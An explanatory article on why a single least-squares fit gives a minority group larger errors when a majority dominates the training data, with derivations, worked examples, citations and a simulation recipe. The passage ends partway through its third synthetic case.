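# How least-squares fitting gives demographic groups unequal errors when one group dominates the training data

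## What least squares does and what a group error is

A regression model is a formula that predicts a number from measured facts about a case, called inputs. It might predict a first-year college grade from a test score, or a yearly medical cost from age and diagnoses. Analysts set the formula's coefficients using past cases with known outcomes. Each past case is one row of the training data, and its residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. If a student earned a grade average of 3.4 and the model predicted 3.1, the residual is +0.3 and the model underpredicted. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared residual over all rows. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling. It also gives large residuals more weight, so one residual of 3 adds as much to the average as nine residuals of 1.

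The average treats all rows alike, whoever they describe. Suppose the rows come from two demographic groups, a majority A and a minority B, and the model has no input for group membership. One model for everybody, with each row counting equally, is a *pooled fit*. The *group share*, p, is the fraction of training rows that belong to A. A *group error* is the mean squared error over the members of one group only. The quantity that least squares minimises is then

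overall error = p × (error in A) + (1 − p) × (error in B).

With p at 0.9, cutting A's error by 1 lowers the total as much as cutting B's error by 9.

### A good average and a badly served group

Suppose a data set is so large that sampling error is negligible, with 90 per cent of its rows from group A and the rest from group B. There is one input, x, which is −1 for half of each group and +1 for the other half. The outcome is 2x plus random noise in group A and x plus random noise in group B. The noise has variance 1 in both groups.

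At x = +1, outcomes average 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The pooled line predicts 1.9, the average over everybody with that input, and by symmetry it predicts −1.9 at x = −1. So the line misses A's average by 0.1 and B's by 0.9. The squares of these errors are 0.01 and 0.81, and the noise adds 1 to each.

| | Group A | Group B | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rows | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Error from noise alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
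| Mean squared error of the pooled fit | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Average residual | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overall error of 1.09, against an unavoidable 1.00, gives an analyst little reason to look further, even though the error for one person in ten is 81 per cent higher than it needs to be.

The unavoidable 1.00 is the *noise floor*, the part of a group's error that no model using the available inputs could remove. A group can have high error because of its noise floor alone. If both groups had the same slope and group B had noisier outcomes, with variance 1.81, the table would show the same 1.81 for B, but all of it would be noise. *Excess error* measures the part due to the fit. It is a group's error minus the error of the best model of the same form fitted to that group alone. A line fitted to group B alone would have slope 1 and error 1.00, so B's excess error under the pooled fit is 0.81,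 compared with 0.01 for A.

The bottom row of the table shows the *mean residual*, the average of observed minus predicted values in a group. It is positive when the model's predictions for the group are too low on average. Here it is zero for both groups. For B, the line is 0.9 too high at one end and 0.9 too low at the other, and these errors cancel. A zero mean residual therefore doesn't show that the model fits a group well.

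When groups differ in level, their mean residuals differ too, and group size affects how far each one is from zero. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) predicted first-year grades for 223,858 students at 171 American institutions from scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, fitting one regression per institution. When the mathematics score was the input, the mean residual was 0.01 grade points for the 184,083 students whose best language was English and −0.11 for the 3,458 whose best language was not English. Marini and colleagues point out that the largest group's mean residual should be closest to zero through size alone, because residuals have to balance out over the whole sample. Men and women were much closer in number, and their mean residuals were similar in size, at −0.16 and +0.12 respectively, when both sections of the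 test were used.

The single line in the numerical case is a *misspecified model*, meaning one whose form cannot express the true relation in every group at once. A straight line correctly describes each group on its own, but no single line can describe both because their slopes differ. If both groups had slope 2, the pooled fit would be correct for everyone at any group share, and B would benefit from A's rows.

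### Where the claim comes from

Concern about using one regression line for all groups is older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to T. Anne Cleary, who worked on educational tests in the 1960s. Cleary called a test biased for a subgroup if the score predicted from the common line is "consistently too high or too low" for its members. In the vocabulary above, such a subgroup has a nonzero mean residual. Cleary's definition does not involve group size, so it can detect a poor fit but gives no reason to expect the minority to be the group with that fit.

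That reason has two forms. Hardt (2014), in *How big data is unfair*, argued from the amount of data. Classifiers, models that predict a category instead of a number, generally improve with more training examples, and there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities. So models of minorities tend to be worse, even if nobody's prejudice has affected the data. Hardt noted that this argument assumes that what a model learns from the general population doesn't carry over to the minority. If the two groups form one homogeneous population, extra rows from either may help both.

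In the same essay, Hardt gave an early version of a different argument, using the example of a social network that sorts user names into real and fake. A short, common name suggests a real person in one culture, but real names in another are often long and unique, so a pattern that holds for the majority can reverse in the minority. Hardt wrote that a standard classifier trained on the whole population would essentially recover the majority's solution. An overall error of 5 per cent might then mean a 50 per cent error on ethnic names and none on the rest, which would require ethnic names to make up a tenth of the data.

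Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, present this second argument under the heading "Minimizing Average Error Fits Majority Populations". They separate it from bias encoded in the data, such as arrest records that stand in for crime and reflect where police patrol. In their SAT example, members of the majority hire tutors and take the exam several times, reporting only their highest score, while members of the minority do neither. Scores will be higher in the majority, and the same score will predict different college performance in each group. If a single model that does not use group membership cannot fit both populations, it will fit the majority, because the majority's rows dominate the overall error. Chouldechova and Roth do not state the direction of the resulting mistake, but their example implies that a line that follows the majority would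 underpredict the minority's grades, because an untutored student is probably better prepared than a tutored student with the same score.

The SAT story is best read as a thought experiment, because it explains a mechanism correctly but rests on a premise that data from actual admissions tests mostly contradict. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, tested almost exactly this premise on students who entered several highly selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. They let the relation between test scores and first-year grades differ by background and found it quite similar. Where there was a gap, students from less advantaged high schools did slightly worse than others with the same score, though the difference was not statistically significant. These are enrolled students at elite colleges, which limits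 how well the result generalizes. But in the much broader sample of Marini and colleagues, SAT scores also overpredicted the grades of Black students, by 0.13 points, and of students whose parents had no high school diploma, by 0.04. Cleary's earlier study of three colleges had found little evidence of bias in either direction.

In *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, Morgenstern and Roth (2021) give an example in which unequal errors are harder to mistake for the effect of biased records. Colleges try to identify talented applicants partly by the number of Advanced Placement science courses they took, which are college-level classes that some American high schools offer. Taking none is a bad sign at a well-resourced suburban school but means very little at a poorly resourced city school, which may not offer any. Talent may be equally common in both populations and equally predictable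 within each, with every outcome recorded correctly. If suburban students are the majority, a single model that minimises overall error will still treat taking none as a bad sign for everyone, and will penalise city applicants whose schools did not offer these courses.

They also gave a simple example. Two thirds of people belong to a group in which a yes-or-no input always matches the outcome, and one third belong to a group in which it never does. A classifier that can use group membership can predict every outcome correctly. The best classifier without access to group membership copies the input, so it is right for every majority member and wrong for every minority member, and its overall error rate is one third.

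Least squares is less extreme than the toy classifier, which fits only the majority. With the same input and outcome coded as −1 and +1, the pooled line has a slope of one third, which lies between the majority's slope of +1 and the minority's slope of −1 but is closer to the majority's. The mean squared error is about 0.44 for the majority and 1.78 for the minority.

### Scarce data and a shared model

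Hardt's argument about sample size and Chouldechova and Roth's argument about average error often appear together. Both imply that the model will do worse on the minority, but for different reasons. The first, the scarce-data claim, is that there are too few minority rows to learn the minority's pattern accurately. The second, the shared-model claim, is that one model cannot express both groups' patterns, even if both are known accurately.

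Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, named the two problems separately. *Representation bias* comes from having too few examples from some part of the population. They note that it can occur even when the sample perfectly reflects the population, if a group makes up only 5 per cent of that population. *Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for populations that differ in how inputs relate to outcomes.

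Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, made the separation quantitative. They split each group's expected mean squared error into three parts that add up exactly:

- noise, which corresponds to the noise floor;
- variance, the error that arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model;
- bias, in the statistical sense: the squared gap between the model's average prediction over many training samples and the best possible prediction.

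Scarce data increases variance, and a model too rigid to suit both groups adds bias. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the group's number of rows. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving the constant δ, which contains the noise and whatever bias remains in the limit.

This limits Hardt's pessimism about sample size. Hardt doubted that the disparity could be corrected, because any trick for learning more from less data would benefit the majority too. Such a trick would help both groups, but if they follow the same curve, halving the shrinking term for everyone also halves the gap between them. More data closes gaps due to scarcity, but not a gap in δ. In the numerical case above, even if the data set had a billion rows, with a hundred million from group B, the pooled slope would still be 1.9 and B's excess error still 0.81, although that is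 enough data to estimate B's slope almost perfectly.

Scarce data and a shared model call for different remedies, but a remedy that works may not show which was the cause. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects images of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. Suresh and Guttag attribute the original problem to a lack of data on women. That may well be right, but her remedy increased both the number of women's images and their share of the total. The extra images would help if the cause was scarce data. The larger share would help if the cause was the shared model, though it would make the detector somewhat less accurate for men. To tell the two causes apart, she would have to add images in the old proportions, or change the proportions while keeping the number of women's images fixed. Chouldechova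 and Roth remark that gathering data can partly relieve the problem, but for a rigid shared model, more data in the same proportions does not help.

The shared-model claim is the main concern for anyone examining a least-squares fit. Scarce data is a difficulty for every learning method, but a pooled line has one slope, estimated from all the rows together. If the inputs are distributed alike in both groups, B's small numbers therefore do not make the estimate any noisier for B than for A. A shared model is also often a requirement. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is commonly read as ruling out separate lending models for different groups.

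Fallah and colleagues separate the two claims in their analysis of one linear model serving two groups. Even with full knowledge of the population, there is a range of best available models, one for each weight that the majority's error could be given. If the majority is 90 per cent of the population, its weight is 0.9 when groups count by size and 0.5 when they count equally. More data does not remove the need to choose a weight. Training on a finite sample then adds to the weighted error, and they show that the effect can be very uneven, raising one group's error while lowering the other's.

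In the numerical case, sampling error can affect the two groups very differently. If an unlucky sample gives a slope of 2.0 instead of 1.9, the overall error rises by only 0.01, from 1.09 to 1.10. Group A's error falls from 1.01 to 1.00, while group B's rises from 1.81 to 2.00. A slope of 1.8, which is off by the same amount in the other direction, also gives an overall error of 1.10, but B's error is then 1.64.

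## How the pooled fit divides error between groups

The simplest model has no inputs and predicts the same number for everyone. Suppose every member of group A has the outcome a, every member of group B has the outcome a + D, and there is no noise. A fraction p of the rows come from A. Least squares picks the constant c that minimises

p(c − a)² + (1 − p)(a + D − c)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

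p(c − a) = (1 − p)(a + D − c).

Each group's share times its distance from the constant is the same, so the distances are inversely proportional to the shares. Since the distances add up to D, the constant lies (1 − p)D from A's value and pD from B's. A constant fitted to either group alone would fit that group exactly, so all of the pooled fit's squared error is excess error. It equals (1 − p)²D² in the majority and p²D² in the minority.

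When the majority, A, makes up 90 per cent of the rows and the minority, B, makes up 10 per cent, B's excess error is 81 times A's. Because A has nine times as many rows, the constant is nine times further from B's value than from A's, and each group's excess error is the square of that distance. If the outcome is in dollars, predictions for B miss by nine times as many dollars as predictions for A, and the 81 is a ratio of squared dollars.

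The group totals are less unequal than these averages. B has a ninth as many members as A, so its total excess error is nine times A's. Averaged over all rows, the excess error from pooling is p(1 − p)D². The minority accounts for a fraction p of it, which here means that 10 per cent of the people have 90 per cent of the excess error.

| Majority share | Excess error in A | Excess error in B | Ratio, B to A | Excess error over all rows |
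|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 | 0.01 |

These values are for D = 1. As A's share of the training data rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the ratio rises from 81 to 9,801, but B's excess error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Almost all of the change in the ratio comes from A's excess error shrinking towards zero. B's excess error can never exceed D², the value it would have if the model were fitted to A alone, so a very large ratio is a poor guide to how badly the model fits B, which depends more on the size of D.

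The last column shows the opposite pattern. Pooling raises the overall error most when the groups are equal in size, and this increase shrinks as one group comes to dominate. Someone who monitors only the overall error therefore gets the least warning in the data sets where B's excess error is highest.

Noise leaves the excess errors unchanged but can reverse the order of the group errors. Suppose D is 1, groups A and B make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data, and the noise variance is 2 in A and 1 in B. The group errors are then 2.01 in A and 1.81 in B, so the minority looks better served even though pooling adds 0.81 to its error and only 0.01 to the majority's. Fallah and colleagues give a similar condition for a model fitted to one group and applied to both. The group used to fit the model has the lower error unless its noise variance exceeds the other group's by more than the other group's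 excess error under that model.

### Adding inputs

When the model has inputs, the groups differ in their coefficients instead of in a single value, but the pooled fit balances them in the same way. Let b be the coefficients of the pooled fit, and let b_A and b_B be the coefficients that least squares would give each group alone. Each group's *second-moment matrix*, S_A or S_B, contains the average product of every pair of inputs in that group. If the inputs average zero, the diagonal entries are their variances and the other entries are their covariances.

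Using b instead of b_A raises A's error by

(b − b_A)ᵀ S_A (b − b_A),

which is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions for members of A. This is A's excess error, and B's has the same form. If n_A and n_B are the row counts, the pooled fit minimises n_A times A's excess error plus n_B times B's, because nothing else in the sum of squares depends on b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

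n_A S_A (b − b_A) = n_B S_B (b_B − b),

and solving for b gives

b = (n_A S_A + n_B S_B)⁻¹ (n_A S_A b_A + n_B S_B b_B).

The pooled coefficients are thus a weighted average of the two groups' own coefficients, where each group's weight is its row count times its second-moment matrix. Fallah and colleagues derive the same formula with a weight chosen by the analyst in place of the row counts. Setting that weight to the group's share of the data gives the pooled fit. They explain that the inputs matter as well as the row counts because a given error in a coefficient increases prediction error more in a group where the input takes larger values. The fit therefore stays closer to that group's coefficients. Even if both groups count equally, a plain average of b_A and b_B is not generally the best compromise.

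Because the pooled fit averages the groups' coefficients with matrix weights, it can give a coefficient that is wrong for every group, even when the true value is the same in all of them. Suppose there are two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. They are uncorrelated in A and have a correlation of 0.8 in B. The coefficient on input 1 is 1 in both groups, while the coefficient on input 2 is 2 in A and 3 in B. The pooled coefficient on input 1 is 1.07 when A makes up 90 per cent of the data and B 10 per cent, and 1.24 when the shares are equal. The pooled coefficient on input 2 is too low for B, and because the two inputs rise and fall together in B, the fit makes up part of the shortfall by raising the coefficient on input 1.

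### A minority with widely spread inputs

The formula is easier to interpret with one input that averages zero in both groups. Let its variance be V_A in A and V_B in B, let the slopes differ by D, and let the average outcome be the same in both groups. The pooled slope then differs from A's slope by

(1 − p)V_B D / (pV_A + (1 − p)V_B)

and from B's slope by

pV_A D / (pV_A + (1 − p)V_B).

Each group's excess error is the square of its distance times its own variance. Dividing B's by A's gives

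(p / (1 − p))² × V_A / V_B.

If the variances are equal, this ratio equals the squared ratio of the shares, as with the single constant. If B's inputs are more spread out, the fitted slope is closer to B's own, which multiplies the ratio by (V_A / V_B)². But any remaining slope error adds more to B's error, because more of its members are far from the centre, and this multiplies the ratio by V_B / V_A. Together, the two effects multiply the ratio by V_A / V_B.

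The table shows this for the earlier example, with slopes of 2 in group A and 1 in group B, shares of 90 and 10 per cent, and V_A = 1.

| V_B | Pooled slope | Excess error in A | Excess error in B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.0007 | 0.24 | 324 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 81 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

With a variance of 9, the minority has as much influence on the slope as the majority, and the fitted slope is halfway between theirs. The minority's excess error is still larger than it was with a variance of 1, because a slope error of 0.5 over a wide range adds more error than a slope error of 0.9 over a narrow one. The two groups have the same excess error only at a variance of 81, and above that the majority's is larger.

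Economists know this weighting from the separate problem of estimating an average effect across a population. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) consider a regression in which urban and rural residents have separate intercepts but share a slope. The estimated slope is an average of the two sectors' slopes, each weighted by the sector's share of the sample times the variance of the input within it. The variance matters because, as Solon and colleagues note, extreme values of an input have particularly large influence on a least-squares fit. Weighting the rows to correct the sectors' shares doesn't remove this influence. Because the sectors have separate intercepts, each variance is measured around the sector's own average. If the groups share an intercept too, any difference between their average inputs also affects the slope.

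The effect of spread can be large in real data. Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic (2014), in *Broken or Fixed Effects?*, reanalysed Karlan and Zinman's experiment, which randomised interest rates on microloan offers in South Africa. High-risk borrowers received offers over a wider range of rates. They made up 78.3 per cent of the sample but had 89.7 per cent of the weight in the pooled slope, while low-risk borrowers made up 12.5 per cent and had 4.3 per cent of the weight. Low-risk borrowers responded far more strongly to the interest rate, with an estimated effect of −32.4 against −2.7 for high-risk borrowers. The pooled estimate was −4.4, whereas weighting each group by its share of the sample would have given about −7.1.

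These are risk categories, not demographic groups, but the arithmetic is the same. The majority had the wider spread, which left the minority worse off than its share of the data alone would have. Gibbons and colleagues reanalysed eight influential economics papers, and in five of them the pooled estimate differed by more than 10 per cent from an average weighted by group size. An analyst who knows only the group shares can therefore misjudge badly where a pooled line lies.

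### Why mean residuals have to balance

Differences in level follow a stricter rule. If a model has an intercept, least squares can raise or lower all of its predictions by the same amount. At the minimum no such shift can reduce the error, which requires the residuals to average zero over the training rows. Splitting that average by group gives

p × (mean residual in A) + (1 − p) × (mean residual in B) = 0.

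If group A makes up 90 per cent of the training data and group B makes up 10 per cent, B's mean residual is therefore nine times as large as A's, with the opposite sign. A model that overpredicts medical costs for the majority by an average of $100 must underpredict them for the minority by an average of $900.

This rule holds for any other inputs, even if the model describes the data poorly. It also holds for curved models and neural networks trained on squared error, if they can shift all predictions by a constant and training has reached a minimum. In the SAT data of Marini and colleagues, the mean residuals of −0.16 for men and +0.12 for women fit the rule if men were about 43 per cent of the sample. With three or more groups, the mean residuals weighted by each group's share still sum to zero, but the shares no longer determine the ratio between any two groups' mean residuals.

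The rule holds exactly only for the data used for fitting. It holds approximately for new data with the same make-up, and may fail badly if the relation between inputs and outcomes has shifted. It also does not imply a gap between the groups' mean residuals, since both can be zero, as in the numerical example with two slopes.

For a model with an intercept, a group's excess error equals its squared mean residual plus the variance, within the group, of the difference between the pooled predictions and those of the group's own best model. The minority's squared mean residual is always (p / (1 − p))² times the majority's, where p is the majority's share of the data. At shares of 90 and 10 per cent, it is 81 times as large. Widely spread inputs can give a minority more influence on the slope, but they do not change this ratio.

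### When the effect vanishes

If b_A and b_B are equal, their weighted average is the same whatever the weights, so the group share doesn't affect the fit, apart from sampling error. Imbalance therefore produces a gap only if the groups need different coefficients. The fit can also be poor without imbalance. If two groups of equal size need constants that differ by D, each has an excess error of D²/4.

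The coefficients agree when one relation holds in both groups and the model can express it. The same condition appears in research on *covariate shift*, where the inputs are distributed differently in training and in use but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews this condition for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Least squares is maximum likelihood for normally distributed noise of constant variance. If the model can express the true relation, the ordinary fit leads to the best model for the new inputs too. Otherwise, the fit suits the training distribution and may be very different from the best model elsewhere. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) concludes that maximum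 likelihood is also enough with limited data, provided the model can express the true relation.

Both parts of the condition matter. Suppose the outcome is exactly x² for everybody, so that both groups follow the same law. Half of A's members have x = 0 and half have x = 1, while B's are split evenly between x = 2 and x = 3. A straight line fits either group perfectly, but A's line has slope 1 and B's has slope 5. With shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the pooled line has slope 2.34, and the mean squared error is 0.47 in A and 3.16 in B. The mean residuals are −0.13 in A and +1.18 in B. B's is nine times as large, as it must be with these shares when the model includes an intercept. The mean squared errors differ by a factor of only about seven, because B's inputs lie far from the centre and strongly influence the line. Adding x² as an input removes the error in both groups, even without information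 about group membership.

The other way to remove the gap is to give each group its own intercept and its own coefficient on every input. The sum of squares then splits into two parts with no coefficients in common, so minimising it amounts to running two regressions, and the majority's rows no longer affect the minority's predictions. A separate intercept alone brings each group's mean residual to zero but leaves the slopes pooled, as in the urban and rural regression. Shinkre and Hazlett (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, likewise trace the odd weights in pooled effect estimates to differences between groups that the regression leaves out.

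Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, show where the group share enters when data are limited. They study two groups with identically distributed inputs, equal noise and different coefficients. Their model passes the inputs through fixed random transformations and then fits the results by least squares. They split the minority's expected error into three parts:

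- a variance term, which depends on the noise but not on either group's coefficients;
- a term for how poorly the model would recover the minority's relation if everyone followed it;
- a *misspecification* term, which depends on the difference between the groups' coefficients.

The group share can affect the errors only through the misspecification term, because no other term depends on which group a row comes from. If the two groups have the same coefficients, that term is zero and the group share has no effect.

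Maity and colleagues chose identical inputs as the worst case. If the groups' inputs differ, a flexible model may be able to, in effect, fit each group separately, even without an input for group membership. A postcode or choice of school, for example, can partly stand in for membership. A straight line in one input is not flexible enough to fit the groups separately.

### Whether squaring is to blame

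When each group's outcome is a noiseless constant, minimising the average absolute error leaves the minority worse off than minimising the average squared error. This happens even though absolute error counts each miss in proportion to its size, while squaring turns a ratio of nine into 81. Squaring alone therefore does not explain the minority's poor fit.

Moving the prediction a small step from A's value towards B's raises the error for every member of A by the size of the step and lowers it for every member of B by the same amount. Because A has 90 per cent of the rows, each such step raises the average absolute error, so the best constant is exactly A's value. The majority then has no error and the minority has an error of the full D, compared with 0.9D under squared error. A majority of 51 per cent would give the same result, whereas least squares would place the constant almost halfway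 between the groups.

Under absolute error, each row pulls on the prediction with the same force at any distance, so the prediction moves all the way to the group with more rows. Under squared error, the pull grows with distance, so the smaller group pulls harder as the prediction moves away from it. Higher powers strengthen this effect. If the fit minimises the average distance raised to the power k, with k above 1, the ratio of B's distance to A's is (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/(k − 1). The table gives the distances for D = 1 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent.

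| Error to minimise | Distance from A's value | Distance from B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Fourth power | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Limit of very high powers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the exponent on the errors goes to infinity, only the largest error counts, and the fitted constant is halfway between the groups, as in a minimax fit. Averaging over rows therefore causes the minority's poor fit, and squaring the errors partly offsets this effect.

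Noise within the groups reduces the difference between minimising squared error and minimising absolute error. The constant that minimises expected absolute error is the median, as *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) derives for the outcomes at a given input. Suppose the noise in each group is normal with variance 1. If the groups' centres are 1 apart, the overall median is 0.09 from A's centre, close to the mean's 0.10. If they are 5 apart, the median is only 0.14 from A's centre, while the mean is 0.50 from it. Moving B further away barely changes the median but keeps shifting the mean towards B. So the choice between the two errors matters most when the groups differ greatly, which is also when the minority's errors are largest.

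*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) compares ordinary fitting with a method that gives more weight to badly predicted cases, using each to estimate a single median for two groups, the smaller of which makes up 10 per cent of the total. The example uses absolute error, so squaring cannot cause the imbalance it shows.

A drawback of squared error is that any row pulls harder on the fitted line the farther it is from the line, even if the row is a recording mistake or an extreme case in the majority. A few such rows can move the line away from the minority as easily as towards it.

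### How close the pooled fit is to the majority's own

With many inputs, comparing the pooled fit with each group's own coefficients one at a time is awkward, and a single number for the distance would be useful. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove a bound on the distance between the pooled fit and a fit to the majority alone, which they call the *stereotypical* predictor. The theorem is the linear case of a more general result that they use to study training by gradient descent. They index the majority by 1 and the minority by 0. With A and B in place of those numbers, the bound is

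‖b − b_A‖ ≤ 2 × [σ_max(n_B S_B) / σ_min(n_A S_A)] × (1 + ‖b_A − b_B‖).

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between coefficients. The symbols σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of a matrix. For a second-moment matrix, these are the largest and smallest average squared values that a weighted sum of the inputs can have when the squared weights add up to one. The theorem requires both matrices to be invertible, so within each group no input may be an exact linear combination of the others.

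The fraction in square brackets is the product of two ratios. The first, n_B / n_A, is the minority's row count over the majority's. The second, σ_max(S_B) / σ_min(S_A), compares the minority's inputs in the direction where they vary most with the majority's in the direction where they vary least. If both ratios are small, the pooled fit is almost the same as a fit to the majority alone. The single-input formula also depends on the share and the spread, but the theorem has to allow for the least favourable direction because it covers every direction at once.

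In the numerical case with slopes of 2 and 1, n_B / n_A is one ninth, all the variances are 1, and the groups' coefficients are 1 apart. The theorem bounds the distance from the majority's slope at 2 × 1/9 × 2, or 0.44. The true distance is 0.10. Part of the slack comes from the proof, which applies a result for nonlinear models to the linear case. The weighted-average formula leads to something sharper. Subtracting b_A from both sides of it gives

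b − b_A = (n_A S_A + n_B S_B)⁻¹ n_B S_B (b_B − b_A),

and the length of the right-hand side is at most

[σ_max(n_B S_B) / σ_min(n_A S_A)] × ‖b_A − b_B‖.

In the numerical case this is 0.11. It shrinks to zero when the groups have the same coefficients, as it should. Bachoc and colleagues' bound stays positive in that case because of the 1 inside the last bracket.

The harm to the minority depends on the distance between b and b_B, which is at least ‖b_A − b_B‖ minus the distance between b and b_A. A small ratio in the square brackets, which keeps b close to b_A, therefore harms the minority only if b_A and b_B are far apart. If the groups agree, the pooled fit is close to both. In the numerical case, the sharper bound guarantees that the pooled slope is at least 0.89 from the minority's, and the true distance is 0.90.

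A large ratio can mean that the minority has real influence over some coefficients. Suppose a model includes years since arrival in the country, which is zero for nearly all of the majority. The majority's rows then contain almost no information about that coefficient, so σ_min(S_A) is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful. The minority's rows largely determine the coefficient, even if they are only a tenth of the data. The units of the inputs also matter, because recording years as months changes both the singular values and the distances between coefficients. Analysts should put the inputs on a common scale before comparing the ratio across models.

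## Building a synthetic example that shows the effect

When groups in a real data set have different errors, an analyst usually cannot be sure why, because nobody knows the noise floor or the true relation in each group. In synthetic data, the analyst chooses both and can check results against an exact answer. Four cases, all run with one short program, are enough to show the effect and its limits. In Cases 1 to 3, a single model predicts worse for the minority, B, than for the majority, A. Case 4 is a control with extreme imbalance but no gap in error between the groups.

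### The recipe

The program draws training rows for both groups, fits one line to all of them, and measures the line's error on new rows from each group.

```
draw(group, n):
    x     = n random values, normal, mean 0, variance 1
    noise = n random values, normal, mean 0, variance 1
    true_slope = 2 if group is A, 1 if group is B
    return x, true_slope * x + noise

for p in 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.99:
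    train = draw(A, 100000 * p) joined to draw(B, 100000 * (1 - p))
    intercept, slope = least-squares line through train
    for group in A, B:
        x, y = draw(group, 100000)
        residual = y - intercept - slope * x
        error(group) = mean of residual squared
        print p, group, mean of residual, error(group)
    print p, "overall", p * error(A) + (1 - p) * error(B)
```

The function `draw` produces Case 1 as written. The other cases only require changing `draw`, except that removing the gap in Case 3 also requires an extra input.

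The inputs don't have to be normally distributed. When each group follows a straight line, the expected errors depend only on the mean and variance of the inputs, so inputs of −1 and +1 would give the same results. The noise variance has more effect on how visible the gap is. If it were 25 instead of 1, the errors at shares of 90 and 10 per cent would be 25.01 for A and 25.81 for B, which look nearly equal although B's excess error is still 0.81.

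With 100,000 training rows and a 90 per cent majority, the fitted slope varies by about 0.003 from run to run, which changes group B's error by about 0.006. With 1,000 rows, both figures are ten times as large. The gap is still visible at that size, but the results won't reliably match the exact values to two decimals.

The test set has equal numbers from each group so that both errors are equally precise. If it instead had 10,000 rows in the training proportions, a 99 per cent majority would leave only 100 rows for B, and B's measured error of about 2 would typically be off by 0.28 through chance. With 100,000 test rows per group, it is typically off by about 0.01. The plain average over a balanced test set doesn't give the population's average error, so the last line of the program weights each group's error by its share of the population.

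### Case 1: different slopes

Case 1 repeats the earlier numerical example, with slope 2 in group A and slope 1 in group B, at four different group shares. The results are the exact values that a very large sample would give.

| Share of A | Fitted slope | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Plain average of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
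| 70% | 1.70 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 1.49 |

As A's share grows, the overall error falls from 1.25 to 1.01 while B's error rises from 1.25 to 1.98. An analyst who chose among these four models by overall error would pick the one that is worst for B. At 99 per cent, the line is almost useless for B, since predicting B's average outcome of zero for every member would give an error of 2.00.

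The overall error falls partly because the new line fits the population better, not only because fewer members of B are counted. In a fixed population that is 90 per cent A, a line trained on equal shares has an overall error of 1.25, while a line trained on 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B has an error of 1.09. The second line is better for that population as a whole, but the equally weighted average of the two groups' errors rises from 1.25 to 1.41.

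In a run of the program, each group's mean residual stays within about 0.01 of zero as A's share grows, so a check of average bias misses the gap between the groups even when A makes up 99 per cent of the training data. Splitting B's test rows at x = 0 reveals the misfit. When A makes up 90 per cent of the training data and B 10 per cent, B's mean residual is about −0.72 for rows with positive x and +0.72 for rows with negative x. The same split gives +0.08 and −0.08 for A.

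### Case 2: the same slope at different levels

Case 2 sets the true slope to 2 in both groups and subtracts 3 from every outcome in B. The two groups have parallel lines, and the fitted line runs between them with the correct slope. When A makes up 90 per cent of the data, the fitted line lies 0.3 below A's line and 2.7 above B's, so the mean residuals are +0.3 in A and −2.7 in B. The errors are 1.09 in A and 8.29 in B.

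Checking the average bias reveals the problem in this case, but the overall error is still a poor warning because it can be the same when B's error is very different. If A's share rises to 99 per cent, the overall error falls to 1.09, the same as in Case 1 with a 90 per cent majority, but B's error is 9.82, compared with 1.81 in Case 1.

Giving each group its own intercept lowers both errors in Case 2 to 1.00. It changes nothing in Case 1, because the average input and average outcome are already zero in both groups. Case 1 needs a separate slope for each group.

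### Case 3: one law and a model that is too simple

Case 3 is a variant of the earlier example in which the outcome is exactly x² for everybody. Group A's inputs are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, and group B's between 1 and 2. The program still fits a straight line.

| Share of A | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Mean residual in A | Mean residual in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
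| 90% | 0.039 | 0.285 | 0.063 | −0.04 | +0.35 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 1.051 | 0.017 | −0.01 | +0.87 |

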